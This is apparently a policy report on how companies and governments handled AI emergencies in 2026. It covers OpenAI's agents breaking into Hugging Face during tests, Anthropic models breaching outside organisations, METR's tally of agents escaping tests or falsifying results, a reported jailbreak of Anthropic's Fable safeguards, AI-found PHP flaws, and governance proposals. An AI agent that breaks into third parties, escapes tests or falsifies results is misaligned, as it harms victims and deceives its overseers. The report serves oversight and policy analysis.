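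OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made this estimate after studying the incident and adjusting its monitors to spot the same kinds of behaviour, so they may work less well against agents that behave differently.

### Other break-ins

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The earliest case had gone undisclosed for about three months. A malicious software package that one of the models published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

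OpenAI's admission may have prompted other companies to search their own records, although the timing doesn't prove it. If so, a confidential exchange of near misses, such as the one Nvidia's alliance has proposed, could prompt similar searches without a public scandal.

Meta's and Google's cases arose in tests they ran with Irregular, an outside contractor. Most plans for AI emergencies leave out such contractors. A victim who traces an attack to a contractor's machines may not know whose model was running there, and the developer may depend on the contractor to tell it that something has gone wrong. Emergency contact lists should therefore include the companies that test models as well as those that make them. The British institute's experience suggests they should also include government testers.

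METR has counted 44 incidents in which developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped from tests or falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Most incidents of this kind probably never affected an outside company. They show that misbehaving agents are common, but not how often those agents harm third parties.

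### How far to rely on companies

According to published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, companies took all the steps that stopped the agents. Hugging Face cut them off, OpenAI ended the tests and locked away the models, and JFrog fixed its software. Even an official with full legal powers would have needed those companies to act, and would first have had to find out that OpenAI was involved, which OpenAI itself did not yet know.

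The same record suggests that OpenAI is a poor judge of its own emergencies. It had the earliest evidence and could easily have stopped a test, but its on-call staff let the run of 27 June continue. It also restarted the tests less than two days after the July alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as failing to act on several warnings. The staff lacked hindsight, and agents that misuse internal software during a hacking test may look like a nuisance, which is a reason for someone outside the company to see such alerts too.

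People investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July even though all three fell on weekends, so staffing was not the obvious problem. On 27 June, the investigators made the wrong decision.

The Hugging Face case may also give too favourable a picture of what victims can do themselves. Hugging Face is an AI company with skilled engineers and the hardware to run a large model over a few days, and most hospitals have neither. Its engineers were also analysing an attack that had already ended. In the Medicare case, OpenAI alerted the government, so victims cannot always be expected to notice an attack first.

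The known cases also probably make companies look better at detecting and disclosing break-ins than they are. They exclude any break-in that neither the victim nor the developer noticed, and may exclude some that a developer noticed but kept quiet about.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models involved and analysing their training data. Its review with Redwood was more limited because OpenAI commissioned it and set the dates. A body that could choose its own dates would probably have started with the 27 June alert and continued until at least 20 July, when OpenAI learned where its agents had been.

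## How did companies and governments handle dangerous discoveries made by AI in 2026?

Dangerous discoveries are harder to handle than the Hugging Face case, where a faster warning could only have helped. If an AI model finds a way into most of the world's websites, a public warning reaches attackers before anyone has a fix, so someone has to decide whom to tell first, how much to tell them and when to tell everyone else. Companies and governments faced these decisions twice in late 2026, over flaws in the web language PHP and over weaknesses in encryption.

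### The flaws in PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, including Wikipedia and sites built with WordPress. The non-profit PHP Foundation, which oversees it, had known about the flaws since at least 2024, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). Each proposed fix had drawbacks, and the work stalled. Nobody had yet worked out how to use the flaws in an attack. The Foundation later blamed the delay on its security team's decision-making and a lack of resources.

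Calif, a small US security company, began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 at the PHP Foundation's request, and one of its researchers found an exploitable flaw on 11 August, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Calif belongs to an OpenAI programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, whose security engineers check AI-found flaws before reporting them to open-source maintainers. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws and an unreleased OpenAI model to build the attacks. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, independently found both flaws before the fix was ready. Attackers with similar tools might have found them too, which is a reason to keep such flaws secret only briefly.

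One flaw appears when PHP runs out of memory while answering a request. It stops halfway and may leave unfinished data that it can later treat as valid. The other appears when a fatal error leaves PHP pointing to memory it has already freed, which the next request can then change. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run commands on the server without a password. Because the flaws were in PHP's core, a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no mistakes.

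PHP's maintainers led the repair, which required major changes to that core. OpenAI, Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare helped with research and testing, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. The fix was ready ten weeks after Calif's discovery. The CERT Coordination Center's usual 45-day disclosure deadline would have passed in late September, before the fix was ready, while Google's usual 90-day deadline would have lasted into November.

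The maintainers planned to publish on 22 October. On 20 October the news leaked to the press, and they brought the release forward by a day.

### Who hears first

On the day of the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process, based on the PHP response, for handling critical flaws in widely used software. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes the stages.

| Stage | Who joins | What they do |
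|---|---|---|
| Confirm and fix | Maintainers, researchers and technical partners | Assess the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways round it |
| Head start | Selected organisations that the flaw affects | Adapt the fix for older versions, or write firewall rules that block attacks |
| Governments | Cyber agencies | Support the response |
| Wider circle | More distributors, hosting providers and operators | Prepare for the release |
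| Publication | Everyone | Install the fix, with guidance and continued help from the responders |

When deciding who gets early access, OpenAI would consider whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. It would apply the same criteria to comparable organisations. Each would receive only what its job requires, which could range from a list of network clues that reveal an attack to working attack code.

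These criteria favour a company like Cloudflare, which can protect many websites at once and has staff who are used to keeping secrets. They work against a hospital group, which protects only itself and probably has more people who might let something slip. The hospital group may need weeks to update its booking system, which is a reason to tell it early, but in practice it would hear late and rely on its suppliers.

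The maintainers make the final decision about who gets access. This is sensible when they understand the software best, but PHP's maintainers had left the problem unresolved for two years. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to share a flaw with third parties without the maintainer's consent in some circumstances, so it could warn a government even if the maintainers objected.

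Governments learn about a flaw after the organisations that get a head start, so a private firewall company may know about it before CISA does. A government can't repair PHP, and every extra person who knows raises the risk of a leak. But governments run thousands of websites and may see signs of an attack that companies miss.

In the PHP case, OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, the National Cyber Director's office, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and partners in other countries, according to Help Net Security. The published accounts do not date these contacts or name the foreign partners. President Trump did not name the Force's head until 4 October, Gizmodo reported, so the Force probably joined late. OpenAI's list does not include GOLD EAGLE, the US clearinghouse for software flaws, though CISA may have involved it.

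OpenAI left open whether governments or operators should be able to use a flaw to repair machines they own but can no longer log in to, and how long a flaw should be kept secret. Under the plan, responders would reconsider the timetable if details leaked, attackers began using the flaw, or a stalled repair put users at greater risk.

### The attacks after disclosure

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the official announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and eventually millions, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*.

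Cloudflare turned on firewall rules against the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Websites that used a firewall company without advance notice had to rely on whatever protection that company could put together after the leak. Dataminr, which monitors security threats for its customers, learned of the flaws on the afternoon of 20 October, IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era* reports.

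It is unclear how many attacks succeeded. Amazon's security researchers said attackers were exploiting the flaws widely, while the PHP Foundation told WIRED for a 24 October report that it had seen no successful attack. CISA added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October and gave federal agencies three days to install the fix. These accounts are compatible, because CISA also counts failed attempts as exploitation, and a careful intruder might go undetected for months.

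The precautions also caused disruption. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly while staff installed the update. The Dutch government closed DigiD, which citizens use to log in to public services, and some Norwegian, Finnish and Japanese public websites also went down, according to TRT Haber's *PHP'deki güvenlik açığı nedeniyle dünya çapında çok sayıda site kapatıldı*. Websites running PHP 8.1 or older had no official fix. On 23 October Cloudflare reported that PHP's developers had disclosed a related flaw in the versions people had just installed.

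These shutdowns do not prove that the governments had no warning. A government that knew in September could not have installed the unfinished fix, and patching public servers early might have revealed the flaw. But it could have made a hurried shutdown less likely by listing its PHP websites, finding the ones too old to repair and arranging firewall protection.

### Objections to early access

Early access also gives a company a commercial advantage. A firewall company that knows about a flaw in advance can tell customers it protected them sooner than a competitor that learned about it from the newspapers. Cloudflare reduced the unfairness by protecting free customers too, but that was its own decision. Publishing the criteria for early access, and afterwards the list of companies that had it, would let outsiders check whether the maintainers had favoured their friends.

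Tom's Hardware raises a different objection, that without AI the flaws might never have been exploitable and so would have been harmless. On this view, AI companies are asking for credit for solving a problem they helped to create. But Wiz discovered the attack independently, which suggests that somebody would have found it soon anyway. In a joint statement, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said they expected advanced hacking abilities to be widely available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. They expected this even though AI companies restrict access to their best models. If they are right, the restrictions allow only a few months for repairs.

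In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. Under Project Glasswing it gave the model to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

Large software makers were a reasonable place to start, because one repair by Microsoft protects many computers, including those of a hospital in Nairobi that installs the update. But the hospital could not use the model to check its own booking system, and it had no say in who could use it. Anthropic chose the members, several of which, including Amazon and Google, are also its investors. Nothing suggests that they were poor choices, but a public body making the same decision would normally have to give reasons and allow others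 to apply.

OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, aimed at essential services with few security staff. This partly answers the objection, but OpenAI still decides who qualifies.

### Response teams with access to the models

Several European agencies now use developers' models themselves. OpenAI says it has provided its cyber models to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Almost everything known about the results comes from OpenAI, but other companies have published the fixes, so outsiders can check part of its account.

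ENISA used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. It also reviewed 27 software projects with CERT-EU, the EU institutions' response team, using several companies' models. The projects' maintainers had assessed 88 of the potential flaws and confirmed 95% of them as genuine. That rate is high given how often maintainers complain about false reports from AI tools. However, it excludes findings they had not yet assessed, and the reviewers may have sent them only the most convincing ones.

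The Polish case is closer to an emergency. CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, found six flaws in the software of network devices made by the Latvian company MikroTik, and it had already seen attacks on them. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems, and AI models sped up the analysis. CERT Polska told MikroTik about the flaws, and the company released fixes. CERT Polska then confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks.

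A Polish team and a Latvian manufacturer used an American model to deal with a live threat, apparently without help from the US government. They relied on OpenAI only for access, which it had already granted. If the team had needed to apply for access after seeing the attacks, the attackers would have had longer to use the flaws.

This arrangement depends on the company, and to some extent on Washington. Another order like the one that suspended Anthropic's most advanced models in June could take away a foreign team's tools during an incident. Hugging Face's advice to keep a capable model ready on one's own machines also makes sense for national response teams, even if that model is somewhat weaker.

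### The encryption warning

When a customer connects to a bank's website, the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be watching. They use a calculation that is easy to perform but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. Most of the web has relied on two methods that work this way, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Anyone who found a mathematical shortcut for reversing the calculation could read the traffic without breaking into either computer.

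On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency, citing private disclosures from AI companies, told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not say who had made the discoveries, when, or which cryptographic methods they affected.

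Within hours, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government in a statement urging organisations to adopt the new methods as soon as possible (OpenAI, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*). Large companies rarely agree on a text that quickly, so some of the eight had probably known for days or longer. Prince confirmed that Cloudflare had been briefed, called the matter "a big deal" and said he could not yet give all the details (ABC News, *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

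Telling Cloudflare was useful because it handles encrypted connections for a large share of the web and could start preparing customers before an attacker found the same shortcut. The agencies also said they were bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, chip designers and operators of critical infrastructure. Chip firms have little to do when an agent escapes, but they matter here because some encryption is built into processors, and changing it can mean designing new ones.

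#### The separate lattice papers

Two days before the warning, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum methods. Many readers assumed the warning referred to these papers, but several people with knowledge of the matter have said it did not. A US official told The Wall Street Journal that it concerned a different discovery (republished by Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Prince said Cloudflare's briefing was not about the lattice research either, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026).

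Outside experts could examine the lattice papers, which were public, but not the undisclosed findings. Within days, a group of cryptographers judged the papers interesting but no threat to encryption in use. NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, said it remained confident in its post-quantum methods.

#### The cost of secrecy

The strongest criticism comes from the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). As he understands it, those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret, and any expert who speaks out risks losing access to the most important event in their field. The public has to guess, and he fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed and disruptive upgrade.

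Guesses about the discovery have been fairly specific. In its technical guidance, the NSA told administrators to look for elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve was broken, but cryptographers also use "broken" for attacks that nobody could yet carry out. Neither claim has official confirmation. OpenAI had warned in its PHP plan that even limited details can give a flaw away. The NSA's advice carries that risk, because attackers can use the same information that administrators need to decide what to replace.

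Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weakness. The agency both protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it could have found the weakness years ago and kept quiet in order to use it. He has no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to secret information can tell. But the possibility is a good reason not to make the NSA the only place where a company can report such a discovery.

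There is still a case for secrecy, because publishing the method would help spies at once, whereas replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Spies are already storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and no upgrade can protect those copies. The ordinary deadlines of coordinated disclosure don't work here because the replacement takes so long. PHP's users had a publication date that was weeks away, but the agencies have given no date for publishing these findings, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are keeping the secret longer than necessary.

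#### When allied governments learned

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, but did not say when the centre had learned of it. He referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. Other European authorities responded without saying whether they had received the same information.

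| Authority | First public response | How it learned, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | 3 December | From its US partner, through classified channels, at an unknown date |
| Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | 3 December | Unclear. It cited "information currently available" |
| European Commission | 3 December | Unclear. It said it shared the US concerns |
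| France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI | By 4 December | Unclear. Its notice begins with recent publications |

Claudia Plattner, president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said it was hard to judge the actual risk or when it might arise, according to Arab News' *Germany's cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*. She might have said the same in public even if she had seen the findings, so her statement does not prove that Germany was left out. ANSSI and the German agency both have access to OpenAI's cyber models, but that did not necessarily entitle them to be told what those or other models had found.

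The British warning followed a long-standing intelligence relationship between two governments. A similar warning would be much harder to arrange for a country without such a relationship. A company might not warn that country either, because a developer that has given a discovery to the NSA may no longer be free to tell anyone else. In the PHP case, the maintainers controlled the information, so a foreign response team could have asked them directly if it had known there was a discovery to ask about.

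The companies can still protect people in countries that received no briefing. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already covers about 70% of British internet traffic, and that people whose devices update automatically will get it without doing anything. Cloudflare, Apple and Google can deliver the same upgrade in Germany. The government has to replace the encryption in its ministries' own systems, and German officials are considering shorter deadlines, according to *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026). If the NSA has not briefed them, they are setting those deadlines without knowing how long the old encryption will stay secure.

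## Who should be in charge, governments or companies?

OpenAI and PHP's maintainers decided when governments would join the response to the PHP flaws. In the case of the weakness in encryption, the NSA controlled how much anyone else would learn. When an emergency calls for withdrawing a model or cutting off a data centre, someone has to make the final decision. Governments could lead and call companies in, companies could lead with government support, the two could share a standing body, or a United Nations office could coordinate everyone.

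### Governments in command

A government can enforce its decisions in court, and voters can remove it for bad ones. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, argued that AI labs operate like commercial technology companies "when they should be treated like strategic national assets". Some companies partly agree. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI opposed leaving decisions about frontier risks to "private companies acting alone" (quoted in thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*).

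Governments also have intelligence that companies lack. Since late 2022 CISA has warned organisations more than 4,300 times that hackers were attacking them, according to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, an opinion piece by students at Yale Law School. They want the US government to run an emergency line that would let victims use the best AI models without the usual safeguards for perhaps 72 hours. Companies would supply the models and officials would check who was calling, which is easier for CISA because nearly 7,800 infrastructure operators already use its free scanning service.

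Some warnings also need to come from a public official. DT Next reports that after the PHP fix came out, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made an "urgent request for everyone to take action tonight" and suggested suspending websites that could not be patched promptly. Cloudflare could block attacks on its customers' sites but could not credibly ask a whole country to take its sites offline.

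The company that knows the most about an AI emergency may also have caused it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, admitted after the Hugging Face break-in that the company had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models" (Brockman, in *The Defender's Window*). A developer that misjudged its model before an incident may misjudge it again during the response, when admitting the mistake would drive away customers.

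The usual objection to government command is that officials don't understand the technology well enough. A handful of companies hold most of the expertise, and "the government is playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025). Supporters can reply that officials may consult engineers without letting them decide, much as a health minister consults doctors. But officials would need a way to consult engineers quickly, and in June 2026 the US government did not appear to have one.

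### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, unless it obtained a licence. Fable 5 was the version with strong safeguards that Anthropic sold to the public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

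#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. It has often sent such letters to firms selling chip-making equipment to China. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letter to Anthropic cited two powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

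The US Commerce Department stretched its export rules. It treated an AI model itself as controlled technology for the first time. It also counted using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none. Commerce also turned a rule about particular countries' spies into a worldwide ban that applied even to a hospital in Canada.

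#### The facts in dispute

Mayer Brown cites press reports that a US company told senior officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. The method reportedly gave access to the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, using a method that amounted to asking it to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic also said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

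Commerce did not publish the order or its reasons when it acted, so outsiders could not tell which account was right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak. But an independent evaluator could have tested the company's claim about GPT-5.5, probably within a day, by giving both models the same code and comparing the answers. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. It is unclear whether Commerce consulted those testers before sending the letter.

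#### The cost and the restoration

Anthropic said it had to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The ban on its foreign employees may have prevented some of the engineers best able to fix the alleged weakness from working on it. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that other developers and their customers worried about how far the government would go.

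On 26 June Commerce let certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable stayed off until 30 June, when Commerce ended the order altogether, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Customers were without Fable for 18 days.

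The government may have been right to worry, and Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The secrecy of the June order also made it impossible to rule out a grudge. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports speculation that the government was targeting the company. Commerce could have addressed that speculation by explaining the threat and saying whether other companies' models posed it too.

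The episode is good evidence that a government can get a model stopped quickly, even though it cannot shut the model down itself. It gives little evidence that the government knew whether to stop the model, or how to put things right afterwards.

### One standing body for both

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency now at the research organisation GovAI, writes that in June government and industry "invented the rules of the road in the moment" (Hersman (2026), *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). She blames their lack of regular contact and proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where officials and company staff would analyse threats together, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

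The centre would have secure meeting rooms, its own classified computers and a core of staff with security clearances. Companies would send it suspicious patterns of use, dangerous prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do, but not trade secrets or logs that identify users. Intelligence agencies would add what they know about the people trying to obtain weapons. The centre could also run classified tests on frontier models, which a company cannot do alone because it may not know which questions a weapons programme needs answered.

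A developer might notice someone asking its model about growing a dangerous virus. Another developer might see questions about spraying equipment, and an intelligence agency might know that a hostile state had tried to buy that equipment. None of them alone would have enough to act on, but an analyst who saw all three reports might. The analyst could then send the developers a "tear line" version of the combined report, with the secret sources removed, so they know what to look for.

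Hersman wants companies and the government to govern the centre together. Regulators and the police could not use information that companies gave the centre to punish them, and a safe harbour would protect companies that shared in good faith. Export controls make this protection important, because a developer could break the law by sending someone a finding about weapons, so its lawyers may advise against sharing it. To limit antitrust problems, the centre would combine anonymised data so that competitors did not exchange it directly.

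Under these protections, if a company reported its own negligence to the centre, the government might know about it but be unable to act on that report. The firewall would need to leave victims and regulators free to gather the same evidence elsewhere.

The centre would also reach few people. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and to include only US citizens, which would exclude many AI researchers. She thinks a fully international centre would take too long to negotiate, so she would instead link the American one to allies, starting with Britain's AI Security Institute. CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, notes that some intelligence may be too sensitive for the agencies to share if it could reveal classified sources or methods.

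The proposal also leaves open who would decide on a shutdown. In June the centre could have given Anthropic and Commerce a secure place to examine the same demonstration, which might have settled the facts. If they had still disagreed, the centre would have had no power to decide between them. Because the centre focuses on misuse by hostile actors, it is also better suited to a suspected weapons programme than to an agent that attacks a hospital without being told to.

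#### Using the bodies that already exist

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) propose building on existing organisations. They studied the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry malware and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that governance after a crisis works best when the institutions, experts and monitoring are already in place. Three cases chosen by the researchers can't prove this, but it fits the response to the Conficker worm, in which most of the early members already knew each other.

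Chatham House wants companies to add emergency channels to industry associations and forums, and to include suppliers such as energy, mining and telecommunications firms. Companies would also join international task forces and agree in advance on "red lines" that trigger a joint response, such as shutting down a model or releasing a patch. If the Frontier Model Forum took this on, it would need staff on call and a way to admit outsiders such as Hugging Face.

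Chatham House would give governments' AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, because they already test models with developers and work with each other. Allied countries' institutes could form rapid-response teams to help diagnose problems and coordinate the response. Under defined conditions, each government could also use emergency powers to demand data quickly or restrict a service temporarily, within limits that judges enforce.

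Using existing bodies is quicker than building a new centre, but their existing weaknesses remain. The Forum's members fund it and run its board, and safety institutes often depend on companies for access to unreleased models. An institute that expects to need access to a company's next model may be slow to tell a minister that the current one is dangerous. A legal right to access would help.

### Companies in the lead

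The case for company leadership comes mainly from what companies have done. Nobody at a major developer openly argues that companies should command governments. OpenAI wrote of the PHP response, "We led a coalition of maintainers, researchers, and security providers." Companies supplied much of the expertise in that response, and governments joined after the repair was under way. Companies also took every step that stopped the agents at Hugging Face.

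A company can act on its own systems without a warrant or an interagency meeting, and can often reach customers in many countries at once. Governments have to wait for evidence, legal advice and sometimes each other. If a company can contain a problem by itself, asking it to wait for an official would make things worse.

In its policy papers, OpenAI asks for something more limited. Its blueprint of 21 October 2026, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, businesses that deploy AI and even users to secure the systems they control. Governments would also help to modernise cyber defences and strengthen the public bodies that test models. AI companies would improve their monitoring, security and incident response and give defenders advanced models.

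Other OpenAI documents describe what the company wants from governments in an emergency. In April it called for faster sharing of intelligence about attacks and a "real-time coordination hub" where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share warnings and deploy urgent fixes, according to TechInformed. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's frontier red team, made a similar request to lawmakers, saying the industry needs "good and quick and sensitive channels" for new information about AI threats, Axios reports.

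OpenAI also promises to work on common standards with other developers "with or without government support", although its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wants mandatory federal rules (Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He would require companies to notify an organisation promptly in writing when their models break into its systems and materially access, alter or destroy them. That duty would have covered Hugging Face, and probably Australia's Medicare portal, though "prompt" could still allow a delay like Australia's.

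The main objection to company leadership is that the company makes decisions that affect its own business. OpenAI sells cyber defence tools, and in the PHP response it helped to arrange who got early protection. Lehane concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks" and says democratic standards should replace this. PHP's maintainers, who had little to sell, made the final decision on early access, which a defender of company leadership could cite as a safeguard. It worked because open-source software has independent maintainers, and nobody outside OpenAI has the same authority over an OpenAI model.

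Companies can also lead a response only where they control the systems affected. Canada, Britain and at least seven other countries took government websites offline because of the PHP flaws, according to Mint, and only their governments could weigh the lost services against the risk of an attack.

### A coordinator at the United Nations

A government's emergency order can look like a trade weapon to those it excludes. The June order shut out allies as well as rivals, and no foreign government had a say in it. A coordinator independent of any single country could pass on warnings without seeming to favour one country's companies. Rivals sometimes accept a neutral party for practical reasons, as security companies did when they pooled their Conficker data at a university.

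Chatham House suggests that the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders and start using them without waiting for a treaty. In the version that limits companies' role, a developer would report an incident to its own government. That government would notify the UN office, which would warn other governments. The International Atomic Energy Agency relays notices of nuclear accidents between states in much the same way.

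Governments can take charge of a nuclear emergency more easily, because each plant is in one place and already has a national regulator. An AI agent may be running in three countries before any of their governments hears of it. Even Wilkinson and colleagues, who see a use for the UN, say it generally cannot override sovereign states on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up. Chatham House expects long-term multilateral dialogues to be "too slow-moving to be useful for an emergency response".

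Supporters can answer that a coordinator does not need to command anyone. It could keep the list of emergency contacts, record who warned whom and when, and make sure small countries receive the same notice as large ones. Those tasks need reliable staff more than enforcement powers. But if companies took part only through their governments, the coordinator would hear only what those governments chose to pass on. A direct line to developers and cloud providers would fix that without giving companies a vote.

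### Where the positions part

| | Governments command | Shared standing body | Companies lead | UN office coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick to order a stop, slower to understand the problem | Quick if cleared staff are on duty | Quickest on their own systems | Slowest, because warnings pass through governments |
| Conflict of interest | Officials may favour or punish a company | Companies help to run the body that receives their reports | The leader may have caused the crisis | Few commercial interests, but member states have their own |
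| Secrecy | Can act on evidence the company never sees | A few cleared people see the evidence | Little access to intelligence | Depends on what governments disclose |
| A mistaken shutdown | Courts and voters can object afterwards | Nobody clearly answers for it | The company answers to its customers | Governments still answer for it |
| Gains for competitors | An official order can remove a rival's product | Members may learn about rivals' weaknesses | Companies may choose who gets help | Smallest, because companies are furthest away |

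The June order illustrates the last two rows. No official had to compensate customers for the 18 days they lost, and the Canadian-staffed customer that sued asked a court to cancel the order, which Commerce soon did itself. Making the government pay compensation for every mistaken shutdown would discourage careless orders, but it would also make officials hesitate when an agent was spreading through hospitals. Publishing the reasons afterwards would discourage careless orders with fewer drawbacks.

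The order also gave competitors an opportunity. On 22 June OpenAI released the full version of its GPT-5.5-Cyber model and expanded its cyber defence programme. Constellation Research's *OpenAI expands Daybreak program, updates GPT-5.5-Cyber, lands partners* noted that Anthropic's models were "sidelined" at the time. Companies plan such launches well ahead, and there is no evidence that OpenAI was involved in the order. It is also unclear from accounts of the original tip whether the US company that gave it competes with Anthropic. But if a company can get a rival's product withdrawn by speaking privately to an official, it has a reason to exaggerate.

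The choice of trusted partners raises the same worry. President Trump's executive order of 2 June also provides for them but sets no criteria for choosing them, according to *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the US science policy group FAS. FAS proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital or a small security firm could then see why it had been left out and argue its case.

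### Dividing the work by function

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "in charge" as a single job. Advising, deciding, acting and auditing require different strengths, and the people who are best at one may have a conflict of interest in another. The following division of roles borrows emergency powers and expert teams from Chatham House and regular contact from Hersman.

| Function | Who does it | Limits |
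|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety institutes, independent evaluators and the affected companies' engineers, on call at all hours | Advisers declare their interests. Rivals supply facts but make no recommendation |
| Decide | Each company decides about its own systems. A named official steps in if the company refuses or cannot act | The order is in writing, goes no further than necessary and expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it |
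| Act | Whoever runs the model, machine or network | National response teams contact operators outside the system |
| Audit | A body that took no part in the decision | It chooses the period it examines and reports on both the company and the government |

The 72-hour period is a judgement, chosen to be long enough to cover a weekend and short enough that a mistaken order doesn't last for weeks. The auditor should not be the institute that gave the advice. Chatham House suggests that either a strengthened network of safety institutes or the UN's scientific panel on AI could review what went wrong. The UN panel has the advantage that it would not have been on call during the emergency, and choosing it would also give the UN a role that doesn't depend on speed.

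In the hospital example, the developer would cancel its agent's access key immediately, without having to ask anyone. If a cloud provider refused to isolate the rented machines, the advisers would give their evidence to an official in the provider's country, who could order the provider to do it. The hospital's own government would decide whether to close the booking system. These decisions could happen in parallel because each concerns systems in one country or belonging to one company.

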